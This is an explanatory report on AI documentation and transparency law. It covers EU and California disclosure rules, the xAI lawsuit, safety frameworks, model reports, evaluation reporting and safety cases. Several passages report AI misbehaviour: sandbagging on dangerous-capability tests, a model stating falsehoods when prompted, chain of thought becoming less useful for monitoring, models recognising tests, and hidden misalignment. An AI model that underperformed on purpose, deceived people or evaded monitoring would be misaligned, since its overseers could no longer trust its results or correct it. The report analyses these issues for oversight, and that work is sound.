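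The usual way to keep these records is version control, which the *TechOps* *Model Documentation Template* highly recommends. Programs such as Git, which most software teams already use, store every saved version along with its author, its date and the lines that changed. Git also calculates a hash for each version. Changing a single character in a file produces a completely different hash, and the calculation is designed to make it infeasible to build a second file with the same hash. Each version's hash depends partly on the previous version's hash, so editing an earlier version changes the hash of every later one.

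A developer that controls the whole archive can still rewrite it from March onward and recalculate all the hashes so that the history looks clean. An outsider can detect this only with a copy of an old hash. The developer could send one to the AI Office on release day. It would be a few dozen characters long and reveal nothing about the file's contents. Unfortunately, the Transparency Chapter doesn't require this, though it would take almost no effort.

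Model weights need similar protection, since a customer who downloads them wants to know that nobody has tampered with the copy. The developer can sign the files by combining their hash with a secret key. The customer then uses a matching public key to check that the signature was made with that secret key and that the files haven't changed since. This doesn't work for a model that customers reach only through a web address, because the developer can replace the weights without changing the address.

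An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model, including datasets, earlier models and software libraries, ideally with a version number and hash for each. It is most useful when a component turns out to have a problem. If researchers find illegal images in a public dataset, for example, a company can search its inventories to quickly list the models it trained on that dataset, though the search will miss any model whose inventory omits it.

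None of these tools can show that a record is true. Suppose an engineer enters Heron's compute as 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold. The company can store that number under version control, hash it and sign it, and every check will pass for the next ten years, even if the number is wrong. But the tools make it hard for the company to deny later that it recorded the figure, which an investigator could compare with electricity bills or the computing cluster's logs.

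### What systemic-risk models and high-risk systems add

Heron 1 was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so its developer needs more than the basic form. Annex XI of the AI Act lists what a general-purpose model's technical file must contain, and its second section applies only to models with systemic risk. Springflod's *Annex 11* reproduces this section, which covers evaluation strategies, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for finding the model's limitations. Where applicable, the developer must also describe in detail its adversarial testing, any adaptations of the model (such as fine-tuning) and how the system's software components fit together.

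Measure 10.1 of the Code's safety chapter covers these additions. The developer must keep a detailed description of the architecture, rather than one of 20 words. It must also keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations, their results and its safety measures, and record the key decisions in its risk assessment. Signatories keep their safety and risk-management records for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. An official would need these extra records to find out what the company knew about Heron's dangers, because the basic form covers only how the company built it.

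Annex IV sets out the separate technical file for high-risk AI systems. Lucaj and colleagues summarise its contents as the system's intended purpose and interactions, its design and data, the tests and their results, risk management, and a plan for monitoring the system once it is on sale. The main difference from the model file is that this one describes a system with a stated purpose. If a company builds Heron into a tool that ranks job applicants, it has to say what the tool is for and how well it does that. An error rate is useful here, as it was for the smile detector, because the tool has a specific task to measure it against.

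Lucaj and colleagues wrote separate templates for data, models and applications, so that each team documents its own part and refers to the others' files. They tried the application template on a system that monitors safety on construction sites using video and sensors. Separate templates work well inside one company, where the product team can read everything, but less well for the hiring tool, whose maker may need to know how Heron's developer dealt with bias in the training data. Under the *Model Documentation Form*, that information goes to officials but not to downstream providers, so the toolmaker would have to ask for it separately.

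### The EU's public summary of training data

The public summary of training content is due by the time a model goes on the EU market. The summary covers every stage of training, from the first run to fine-tuning. The template came out on July 24, 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives several purposes for the summary, chiefly helping copyright holders and people whose personal data is in the training set exercise their rights.

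The template asks for very different amounts of detail depending on where the data came from:

- For public datasets, the developer names and links to each "large" one, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public-dataset material in the same medium. It describes the rest in general terms.
- For data licensed from rightsholders, it says only that it has such licences and which media they cover.
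- For other private datasets, it gives names only if they are publicly known.
- For material it scraped from the web, it names its crawlers, describes their behaviour and the kinds of site they visited, and lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- For user data, it says whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services those were.
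- For synthetic data, it names the models that generated it if they are on the market, and otherwise describes them.

The developer also explains how it respected websites that had opted out of data mining and how it removed illegal content.

Under the 3% rule, a developer can leave large datasets unnamed. Suppose 8 trillion of Heron's 20 trillion tokens came from public datasets. The cut-off for naming one would be 240 billion tokens. A book is roughly 100,000 tokens, so a collection of two million books would fall below the cut-off, and the developer could cover it with a general description that mentions copyrighted text. A novelist reading the summary could not tell whether the collection included her book.

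The website list has a similar gap, since it would include a big image-sharing platform but probably not an illustrator's own site with forty drawings. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular site.

The template requires even less precision about the size of the training data. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Two models could both fall in the middle range even if one had ten thousand times as much training data as the other. The template doesn't require the proportions of different sources, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets about how companies curate their data.

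If training on additional data makes the summary out of date, the developer must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. They may leave gaps where information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover, as long as they disclose and justify them. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check whether a developer used any particular work.

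Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries in January 2026, after the duty began but before the AI Office could enforce it. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The four explicit summaries they found came from Hugging Face, a Swiss national project, a Polish-language project and Bria AI, an image-model company that said it trained only on licensed data. Bria had little to disclose because the template requires the least detail about data that a company has paid for. That seems fair to the rightsholders, who already know about the deal, but researchers learn less about such a model than about one trained on scraped data.

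### California's AB 2013

California passed its own training-data law, AB 2013, in September 2024, and the first disclosures were due on January 1, 2026. It applies far more widely than SB 53. California's *Civil Code section 3111* covers generative AI systems, free or paid, that were released since the start of 2022 and that Californians can use, with no threshold for compute or revenue. It exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems made available only to the federal government. The law counts testing, validating and fine-tuning as training, according to the National Law Review.

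Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, covering twelve topics. The summary must say who owns or supplied the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when it was collected and when the developer first used it. It must also give the number and types of data points and say whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information. Finally, it must explain how the data serves the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned the data, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

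The EU's questions are probably more useful to someone trying to trace a particular work, because a rightsholder can search a list of domain names. A "yes" to California's copyright question reveals very little, since any large crawl of the web contains copyrighted text. California's question about owners could be just as useful as the EU's questions if developers answered it fully, but the law doesn't make clear how fully they must answer.

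An earlier draft of AB 2013 would have required a description of each dataset. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup explains that legislators changed this to a high-level summary, recognising that a company's selection of datasets might itself be proprietary. Some developers may now claim that a single summary covering all their datasets is enough. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* says it is unclear whether a phrase like "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would satisfy the law.

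According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into four broad categories: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives a starting date of around 2018. Readers can't tell from it how the data for one model differed from the data for another. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to challenge a thin summary under its Unfair Competition Law.

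### The lawsuit against AB 2013

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, that publishing its trade secrets would destroy its property, and that the law is too vague to follow.

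On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which gets weaker constitutional protection than political speech, and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the decision denied xAI emergency relief but did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

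xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its brief, it described California's only stated interest as "consumer curiosity" and said this was not a sufficient reason to compel speech, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied that the summaries are factual statements about a product and help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported California in a brief described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argued that people need this information as citizens as well as consumers, because a few large companies control what anyone can learn about these systems.

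The court heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is reasonable because the law lists twelve open-ended topics. Popular AI reported that the court had published no decision by November 28. Developers have to publish their summaries in the meantime.

The ruling's effect on other AI laws will depend mostly on how strict a First Amendment test the judges apply. xAI wants the strictest one, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Transformer reports that lawyers fear a broad ruling of this kind could also undermine SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. A ruling that AB 2013 is vague or takes property would probably do less damage to other laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the state, expects California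 to win.

A recent climate case in the same court gives only a hint of how it might treat AI disclosure rules. On November 9 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reporting of indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If the judges draw a similar line for AI, a requirement to list data sources would be less likely to be blocked than SB 53's requirement to assess catastrophic risk.

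### Copyright, trade secrets and safety research

Copyright holders have the most obvious use for training-data records, since they can't object to the use of their work, or ask to be paid for it, if they don't know about it. According to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*, two publishers and a group of authors filed three suits in November 2026 alleging that the companies behind xAI's Grok model had trained it on pirated books. A public summary might help such plaintiffs work out where to look, but neither the EU's nor California's would prove that a particular book was in the data.

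Even a lawsuit may not produce a full list. In another case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, over 17 years, as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* quotes the judge as saying that this "seems rather fanciful to me". Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to document the copyrighted works they knowingly use and let owners check whether their own works are among them. It was still pending when Silberman and Craig described it in October 2025. Such a record would help rightsholders much more than a summary, but it would also be much more dangerous to a developer that had used pirated books. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep their summaries vague, apart from any concern about trade secrets.

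The trade-secret argument still deserves consideration. xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and it told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible for a source that nobody else has thought of, or for the exact proportions in the mix, but hard to believe for broad categories like public web pages, which every competitor uses. California's lawyers say xAI hasn't identified a specific secret that it would have to reveal. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which supports the law, adds in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works that it got from other people.

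Safety researchers want the records so that models can be properly assessed. A group of them told the Ninth Circuit that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data, as reported in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). One of their examples is benchmark contamination, where test questions end up in the training data. The model may then score well by remembering the answers, which may mislead the developer or a regulator about what it can do.

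They are right about the problem, but the current summaries would do little to solve it. To find contamination, a researcher has to search the data for the test questions, and a list of websites is a poor substitute. A biosecurity researcher would want to know whether the developer removed laboratory protocols for growing dangerous viruses, but neither the EU template nor AB 2013 explicitly requires that information. The closest item is the confidential form's question about unsuitable data, which lists illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent and unlawfully processed personal data as examples. A developer could describe its filtering of weapons-related material there, and the AI Office could read it. For outside researchers, supervised access to search the training data would be more useful than a longer public summary, and it would expose fewer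 trade secrets.

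## Safety frameworks and the risk report written before release

Heron 1's technical file records how much data and computation went into the model, but not whether releasing it is a good idea. Developers answer that question in the model report by applying the rules they set in advance in their safety framework.

A company has to write its framework before test results arrive, because by then it has paid for the training run, customers are waiting, and a competitor may be about to release something similar. If staff only then begin to discuss how much danger is too much, they will be tempted to set the limit just above the new model's score.

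### What goes into a framework

The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, contains the EU's rules for companies that sign it. For each serious risk, the company defines a series of tiers, mostly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company also describes in general terms which safeguards each tier requires, and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far. Every signatory must do this for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.

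Anthropic uses two tiers for chemical and biological weapons risk, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity makes new weapons hard to develop.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two tiers, High and Critical. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI classified as Critical for cybersecurity, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). In tests led by experts, it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating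 system, and built working attacks.

The framework also sets when staff will test the model during training. Companies can schedule these tests by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, or changes in who can use the model or what tools it has. Heron's developer might promise a quick automated set of biology and hacking tests each time training passes another 10^25 FLOP, which would mean three rounds before the run ended at 3.6 × 10^25. If a result is worrying, the company has to investigate further. Whatever the results, it must do a full assessment before the model goes on the market. Staff identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and assess the model again.

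The company must also define who is responsible for what. Under the arrangement the Code treats as sufficient, a board committee oversees the process, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and can't also run research or products. The head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, tells the board whether the arrangement is working. The separation is sensible, but everyone involved still works for a company that wants to sell the model.

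A signatory has to finalise its framework within four weeks of telling the Commission that a model has reached the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year after that, it reviews whether the framework is still adequate and records any breaches of its own rules.

Large developers in California must publish a framework too. SB 53 requires them to describe their approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. But the law has no test for whether a threshold or safeguard is good enough. The Code goes further by requiring signatories to justify how their tiers keep risk "acceptable" and to have a framework that is at least "state-of-the-art". Both terms are vague, but they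 give the AI Office grounds to object to a bad framework.

Some companies keep more than one of these documents. Anthropic has its older, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy both SB 53 and the Code.

### The report on one model

A signatory must give the AI Office its model report by the time the model goes on the EU market. It can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith, but it must immediately hand over an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. Small companies can give less detail.

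The report first describes the model's architecture and training, what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and how it differs from the company's other models. The company also describes how people use the model or are likely to, including any use in building or supervising other models. It lists the available versions and explains how their risks and safeguards differ.

The next document is the model specification, which states how the developer intends the model to behave. It covers the principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority when they conflict, and which topics it should refuse. The developer must include the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI's is the Model Spec.

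A specification describes how a developer wants its model to behave, so readers can use it to judge whether a reported behavior is a defect. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that ask it to state falsehoods, if it judges the harm to be low. Without knowing what Anthropic intended, a reader can't tell whether this is a defect. The specification only records the intention, so the company still has to test whether the model follows it.

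The most important part of the report is the company's justification for considering the risks acceptable. The justification must be detailed and list the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. Suppose Heron's developer argues that Heron is safe to release because it refuses to help with weapons and customers can't retrain it. If the company later lets customers fine-tune Heron, they could train the refusals away and the argument would fail. Writing this down in advance makes the problem harder to overlook when the sales team asks for a fine-tuning service. If one of the listed conditions occurs, the company must update the report. The company must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision.

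The company then presents the evidence. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. If the gap is large, the AI Office can see that safety depends mostly on the safeguards working.

The report must contain all the test results that bear on these risks, along with the tasks, the scoring method and any comparison with human performance. For each relevant evaluation, the company adds at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents the company from choosing flattering examples. Reading the samples can reveal problems that a score doesn't show, such as a model failing a weapons test only because it refused to answer.

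An official who reads five samples will catch a common problem but probably not a rare one. If Heron refused 30% of the questions, five random transcripts would include at least one refusal 83% of the time. If it refused 5%, the chance would be 23%, and the official would need about 59 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and should do so for any important test.

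The company describes what each safeguard does and where it falls short. One example of a limitation in the Code is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. The company also states which kinds of thief, from outside hackers to its own staff, it is trying to keep away from the model's weights, and how its security does this.

The AI Office also learns what the company plans for the next six months, including how it will develop the model further, how future models may differ and which new safeguards it intends to add. This is probably the most commercially sensitive part of the report, but it is also one of the few ways a regulator can prepare for a model before it exists.

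The risk report also includes outside evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the company doesn't have to endorse them. If the company used no outside evaluators, it must show that it qualified for an exception.

Finally, the company reports anything it has learned that changes the risks more widely. The Code's examples include a much cheaper way to train capable models, and a model whose chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, has become harder for people to read. According to InfoQ, OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's chain of thought had become substantially less useful for monitoring. The AI Office would want to know about such a change because it matters to any company that relies on reading these notes to catch misbehaviour.

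Companies can save some work when a new model closely resembles one they have already assessed, but they must justify both that the earlier model was safe and that the new one is similarly safe or safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses similar reasoning. Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). This is reasonable for one new model, but a company that builds ten slightly different models in a row, comparing each only with the last, could end up with one very different from the model it originally tested.

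### California's shorter report

SB 53's transparency report is due before or when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A frontier developer that isn't large could fit its report on one page, with the basic facts below, its website and a way to contact it.

| Topic | California: every frontier developer | California: large developers add | EU model report |
|---|---|---|---|
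| The model | Release date, languages, types of output | Nothing | Architecture, training, abilities, tendencies, versions |
| Use and behaviour | Intended uses and restrictions | Nothing | Actual and expected use, model specification, system prompt |
| Risk | Nothing | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Detailed justification, and when it would fail |
| Tests | Nothing | Only within the summary of results | All relevant results, methods and random samples |
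| Safeguards | Nothing | Summary of other steps taken under the framework | Each safeguard and its limits |
| Outside evaluators | Nothing | How far they were involved | Their reports, or reasons for having none |
| Next six months | Nothing | Nothing | Development plans and new safeguards |
| Reader | The public | The public | The AI Office |

The word "summary" in SB 53 lets large developers write two paragraphs or two hundred pages, and the law encourages but doesn't require them to match the industry's best practice. Still, anyone can read the result, whereas the much fuller European report goes to a regulator that must keep it confidential.

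### Claude Opus 5.5 as an example

Large developers publish most of this material in system cards, which SB 53 allows them to use as transparency reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, opens with summaries of its findings on catastrophic risk, cyberattacks, safeguards and the model's behaviour as an agent (software that carries out tasks on its own). The table compares those summaries, and METR's account of outside testing in the same card, with the contents of an EU model report.

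"Absent" in the table means that those passages don't include the item. Anthropic may cover it elsewhere in the card, in a separate document, or in the confidential copy for the AI Office.

| Item in the EU model report | Rating | What the passages contain |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model | Partial | Main abilities, compared with earlier Claude models; no architecture or training method |
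| Intended behaviour and system prompt | Absent | |
| Why the risk is acceptable | Partial | Short reasons for weapons and AI research; for misalignment, a conclusion and a reference to a separate risk report |
| When that reasoning would fail | Absent | |
| Test methods and results | Partial | Results mostly in words, relative to earlier models |
| Random samples | Absent | |
| Safeguards and their limits | Present | Biological and cyber safeguards, how they compare with earlier ones, and their false alarms |
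| Security of the weights | Absent | |
| Plans for the next six months | Absent | |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Present | METR's summary of its tests |
| Wider changes in risk | Partial | Whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research |

Some of the absent items are published elsewhere. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, is more than 200 pages long. It links to Anthropic's constitution and has a page on training data and methods. The six-month plans are unlikely to appear in any public document, since few companies would tell competitors what they intend to build.

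The summary on biological weapons is short, but it lets readers see what its conclusion depends on and where to challenge it. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model but not a CB-2 one, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that had kept that model out of CB-2. The conclusion therefore depends on the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said it held "with some uncertainty", and any error in that judgement would carry over.

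The card is also more informative than the publicity. The launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026), reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on the company's automated alignment test. In the card, Anthropic adds that in agent tests without the usual production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated. Both statements can be true, but a customer who planned to run the model while adding few safeguards of their own would want to know about the second.

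External testing supported only one of Anthropic's several conclusions. Anthropic writes that the testing was "consistent with" its conclusion on AI research. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. It sought to determine whether the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not set out to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds, and it did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic paid nothing for the work and could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

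OpenAI's system cards follow a similar plan. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has separate sections for the tests relevant to OpenAI's High and Critical tiers, so readers can more easily match a result to the decision it informed. It also covers threat models and internal deployment, and includes a change log. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The Astra card has about 28 pages on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning and about one page on the model's data and training.

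Google's model cards have been less detailed than Anthropic's. In *Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's 150-page card for that model with Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro. He described Google's card as a brief overview that often mentioned a test without giving the result, and found several such omissions in Anthropic's card too. Google has since replaced Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison may no longer be fair.

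### What makes a test result usable

A low score on a dangerous task can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers didn't manage to bring it out. Testers may try to bring it out, which is called elicitation, by using better prompts, extra tools, more attempts or more thinking time. They also need a version of the model without safety training, because a model that refuses to discuss viruses will fail a virology test even if it has the ability to pass.

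Access to such a version makes an outside test much more informative. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software. If a report gives only the score and omits these conditions, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on whether sandbagging affected its tests of dangerous abilities.

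Human baselines help readers interpret a model's score. If Heron gets 40% on a test of fixing failed virology experiments, that is alarming if experts get 35% and reassuring if first-year students get 70%. The report should describe who took the test, how long they had and whether they could use the internet. A small group of tired volunteers makes a poor baseline, and a developer who wanted the model to look harmless might compare it only with exceptional experts.

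Results should also be reported with their range of uncertainty. METR reported a "50% time horizon" for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A reader who saw only the best estimate might not realize that METR couldn't distinguish this model from one with a three-hour horizon.

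A safety margin is the distance a company leaves between a measured result and the level it considers unacceptable. The Code requires one, and says it should allow for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose Heron's developer sets a tier at 50% on a virology test with 100 questions, and Heron scores 40%. Random error on a test of that length is about 10 percentage points either way:

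1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.096

Suppose also that outside teams have usually used better prompts and tools to raise the company's models' scores by about 8 points after release. Adding both allowances to Heron's 40% gives almost 58%, well past the 50% tier. With the same allowances, Heron would have to score about 32% to stay below the tier, so the developer should start adding safeguards at around that score.

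The most detailed guidance on reporting such tests is STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological evaluations that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer who follows it explains:

- which threat the test relates to, and what score would indicate that the model does or doesn't have the dangerous ability
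- how the questions were written and graded
- which version of the model the testers used, and how they elicited its abilities
- the model's results, including the uncertainty
- how people performed, or why there is no human baseline
- what the developer concluded from the results

STREAM comes with a three-page template, which a developer who already has the information could fill in without much trouble. It is a standard for reporting, so following it doesn't improve a bad test, but it does help readers see that the test is bad.

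The advice to decide in advance what a score would mean is probably the most valuable part. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test of how well a model can run a covert influence campaign, which is outside the field STREAM covers. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to separate strong models and the targets were simulated people.

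Both criticisms of the test seem fair. But simulated people could be either harder or easier to persuade than real ones, and a test that is too easy can't show that a model is safe. If a high score can't count as evidence of danger, the company should say so before running the test or find a better one. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the result, since nobody outside the company could have raised the objection without it.

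### From scores to a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a model is safe to release in a particular setting. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Even a well-reported evaluation score doesn't show that a model is safe, so the safety case must explain how the score and the other evidence together support that conclusion. British regulators have long required safety cases for hazardous installations such as nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

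A list of scores for Heron might show 40% on virology, 22% on hacking and 97% on refusing harmful requests. A safety case would start from the claim that releasing Heron through a website won't materially increase the risk of a biological attack. The company might support this claim by arguing that safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests, that it would notice and ban persistent attackers, and that nobody can steal the weights and remove the safeguards. Readers could then ask whether a 97% refusal rate is high enough to support the first argument. They could also see that the third argument has no evidence yet, which they couldn't learn from the list of scores.

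In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe how a developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even if it had the opportunity to do harm. They also consider a future in which developers defer to AI advisers that have proved trustworthy. The inability argument is the easiest to make and the first to stop working as models improve. After OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical tier, it could no longer argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous in cyberattacks, so it had to rely on its safeguards.

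Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a safety case for misalignment. It makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that known misalignment would do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Four smaller claims support the last of these, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately hostile training, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each claim has a stated degree of confidence, such as "somewhat unlikely". A section on limitations describes ways the argument could be wrong.

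Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose two methods would each miss a badly misaligned model one time in five. Both will miss it one time in 25 if they fail for unrelated reasons, but one time in five if they fail for the same reason, in which case the second method adds nothing. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That could undermine both the tests of the current models and the experience with earlier ones, so the four supporting claims may be less independent than they look.

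An argument set out in this way is easier for outsiders to criticise than a list of scores, because it gives reasoning they can dispute. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. Anthropic sent METR a revised document about three weeks after the original, and METR reviewed that too.

A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that caused the fire. An AI developer that has already announced a release date could easily make the same mistake. The best protection is probably a reviewer whose job is to find flaws in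 the safety case, and who has enough access and time to do it.

In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", after disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic was right to change the assessment in response to new evidence. But "low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and most people would not find those risks equally acceptable. The Code permits ratings in words, perhaps because nobody can yet calculate the probabilities with confidence.

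### Developers write and revise their own thresholds

One objection to these frameworks and reports is that the developer chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can change the rules when a model is close to breaking them. Companies do change their rules, as OpenAI did when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and explained why.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities for which it sets thresholds. It said that it already restricted political manipulation through its Model Spec and other policies, that it investigated misuse, and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. The new list was for risks that met five criteria, including that the harm be severe and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised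 to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the change in its requirements publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The argument about persuasion has some merit, since slow changes in public opinion are a different sort of problem from a pathogen and one threshold may not suit both. But a usage policy has no threshold at which the company must stop, so moving persuasion there removed a commitment. The clause about rivals is harder to defend. It makes sense for a single company, which gains little safety by holding back a model if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But if every company adopts the clause, the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone.

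Anthropic has also updated its thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and lists them in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The card for Opus 5.5, from the following month, gives conclusions on both subjects.

Companies can have good reasons to revise their frameworks. They wrote their first thresholds before anyone had much experience testing for these dangers, and some were too vague to apply. Tests also become less useful as models improve. A company that could never change its framework would either be stuck with bad rules or start with promises so cautious that they meant nothing. Revisions are suspicious when they loosen a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it.

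The law now makes framework revisions visible and limits them a little. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories to the Code must keep a change log that explains how and why they changed the framework, and the AI Office gets the unredacted text. They can't drop any of the four compulsory risks. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, a few months after removing persuasion from its own list, so for the European market it has to assess harmful manipulation anyway. It could try to carry over the clause about rivals, but it would have to explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk was acceptable.

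None of these laws sets the thresholds itself. Regulators could one day do so, but they now know less about the models than the developers do, and a number fixed in legislation would be slow to correct, as the compute thresholds already show. An easier improvement would be for a company that changes a threshold to report its next model's results against both the old and new versions. If the model passes both, the change made no difference to that release. If it passes only the new one, the company has to defend the change while people are paying attention.

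## Records of models used only inside the company

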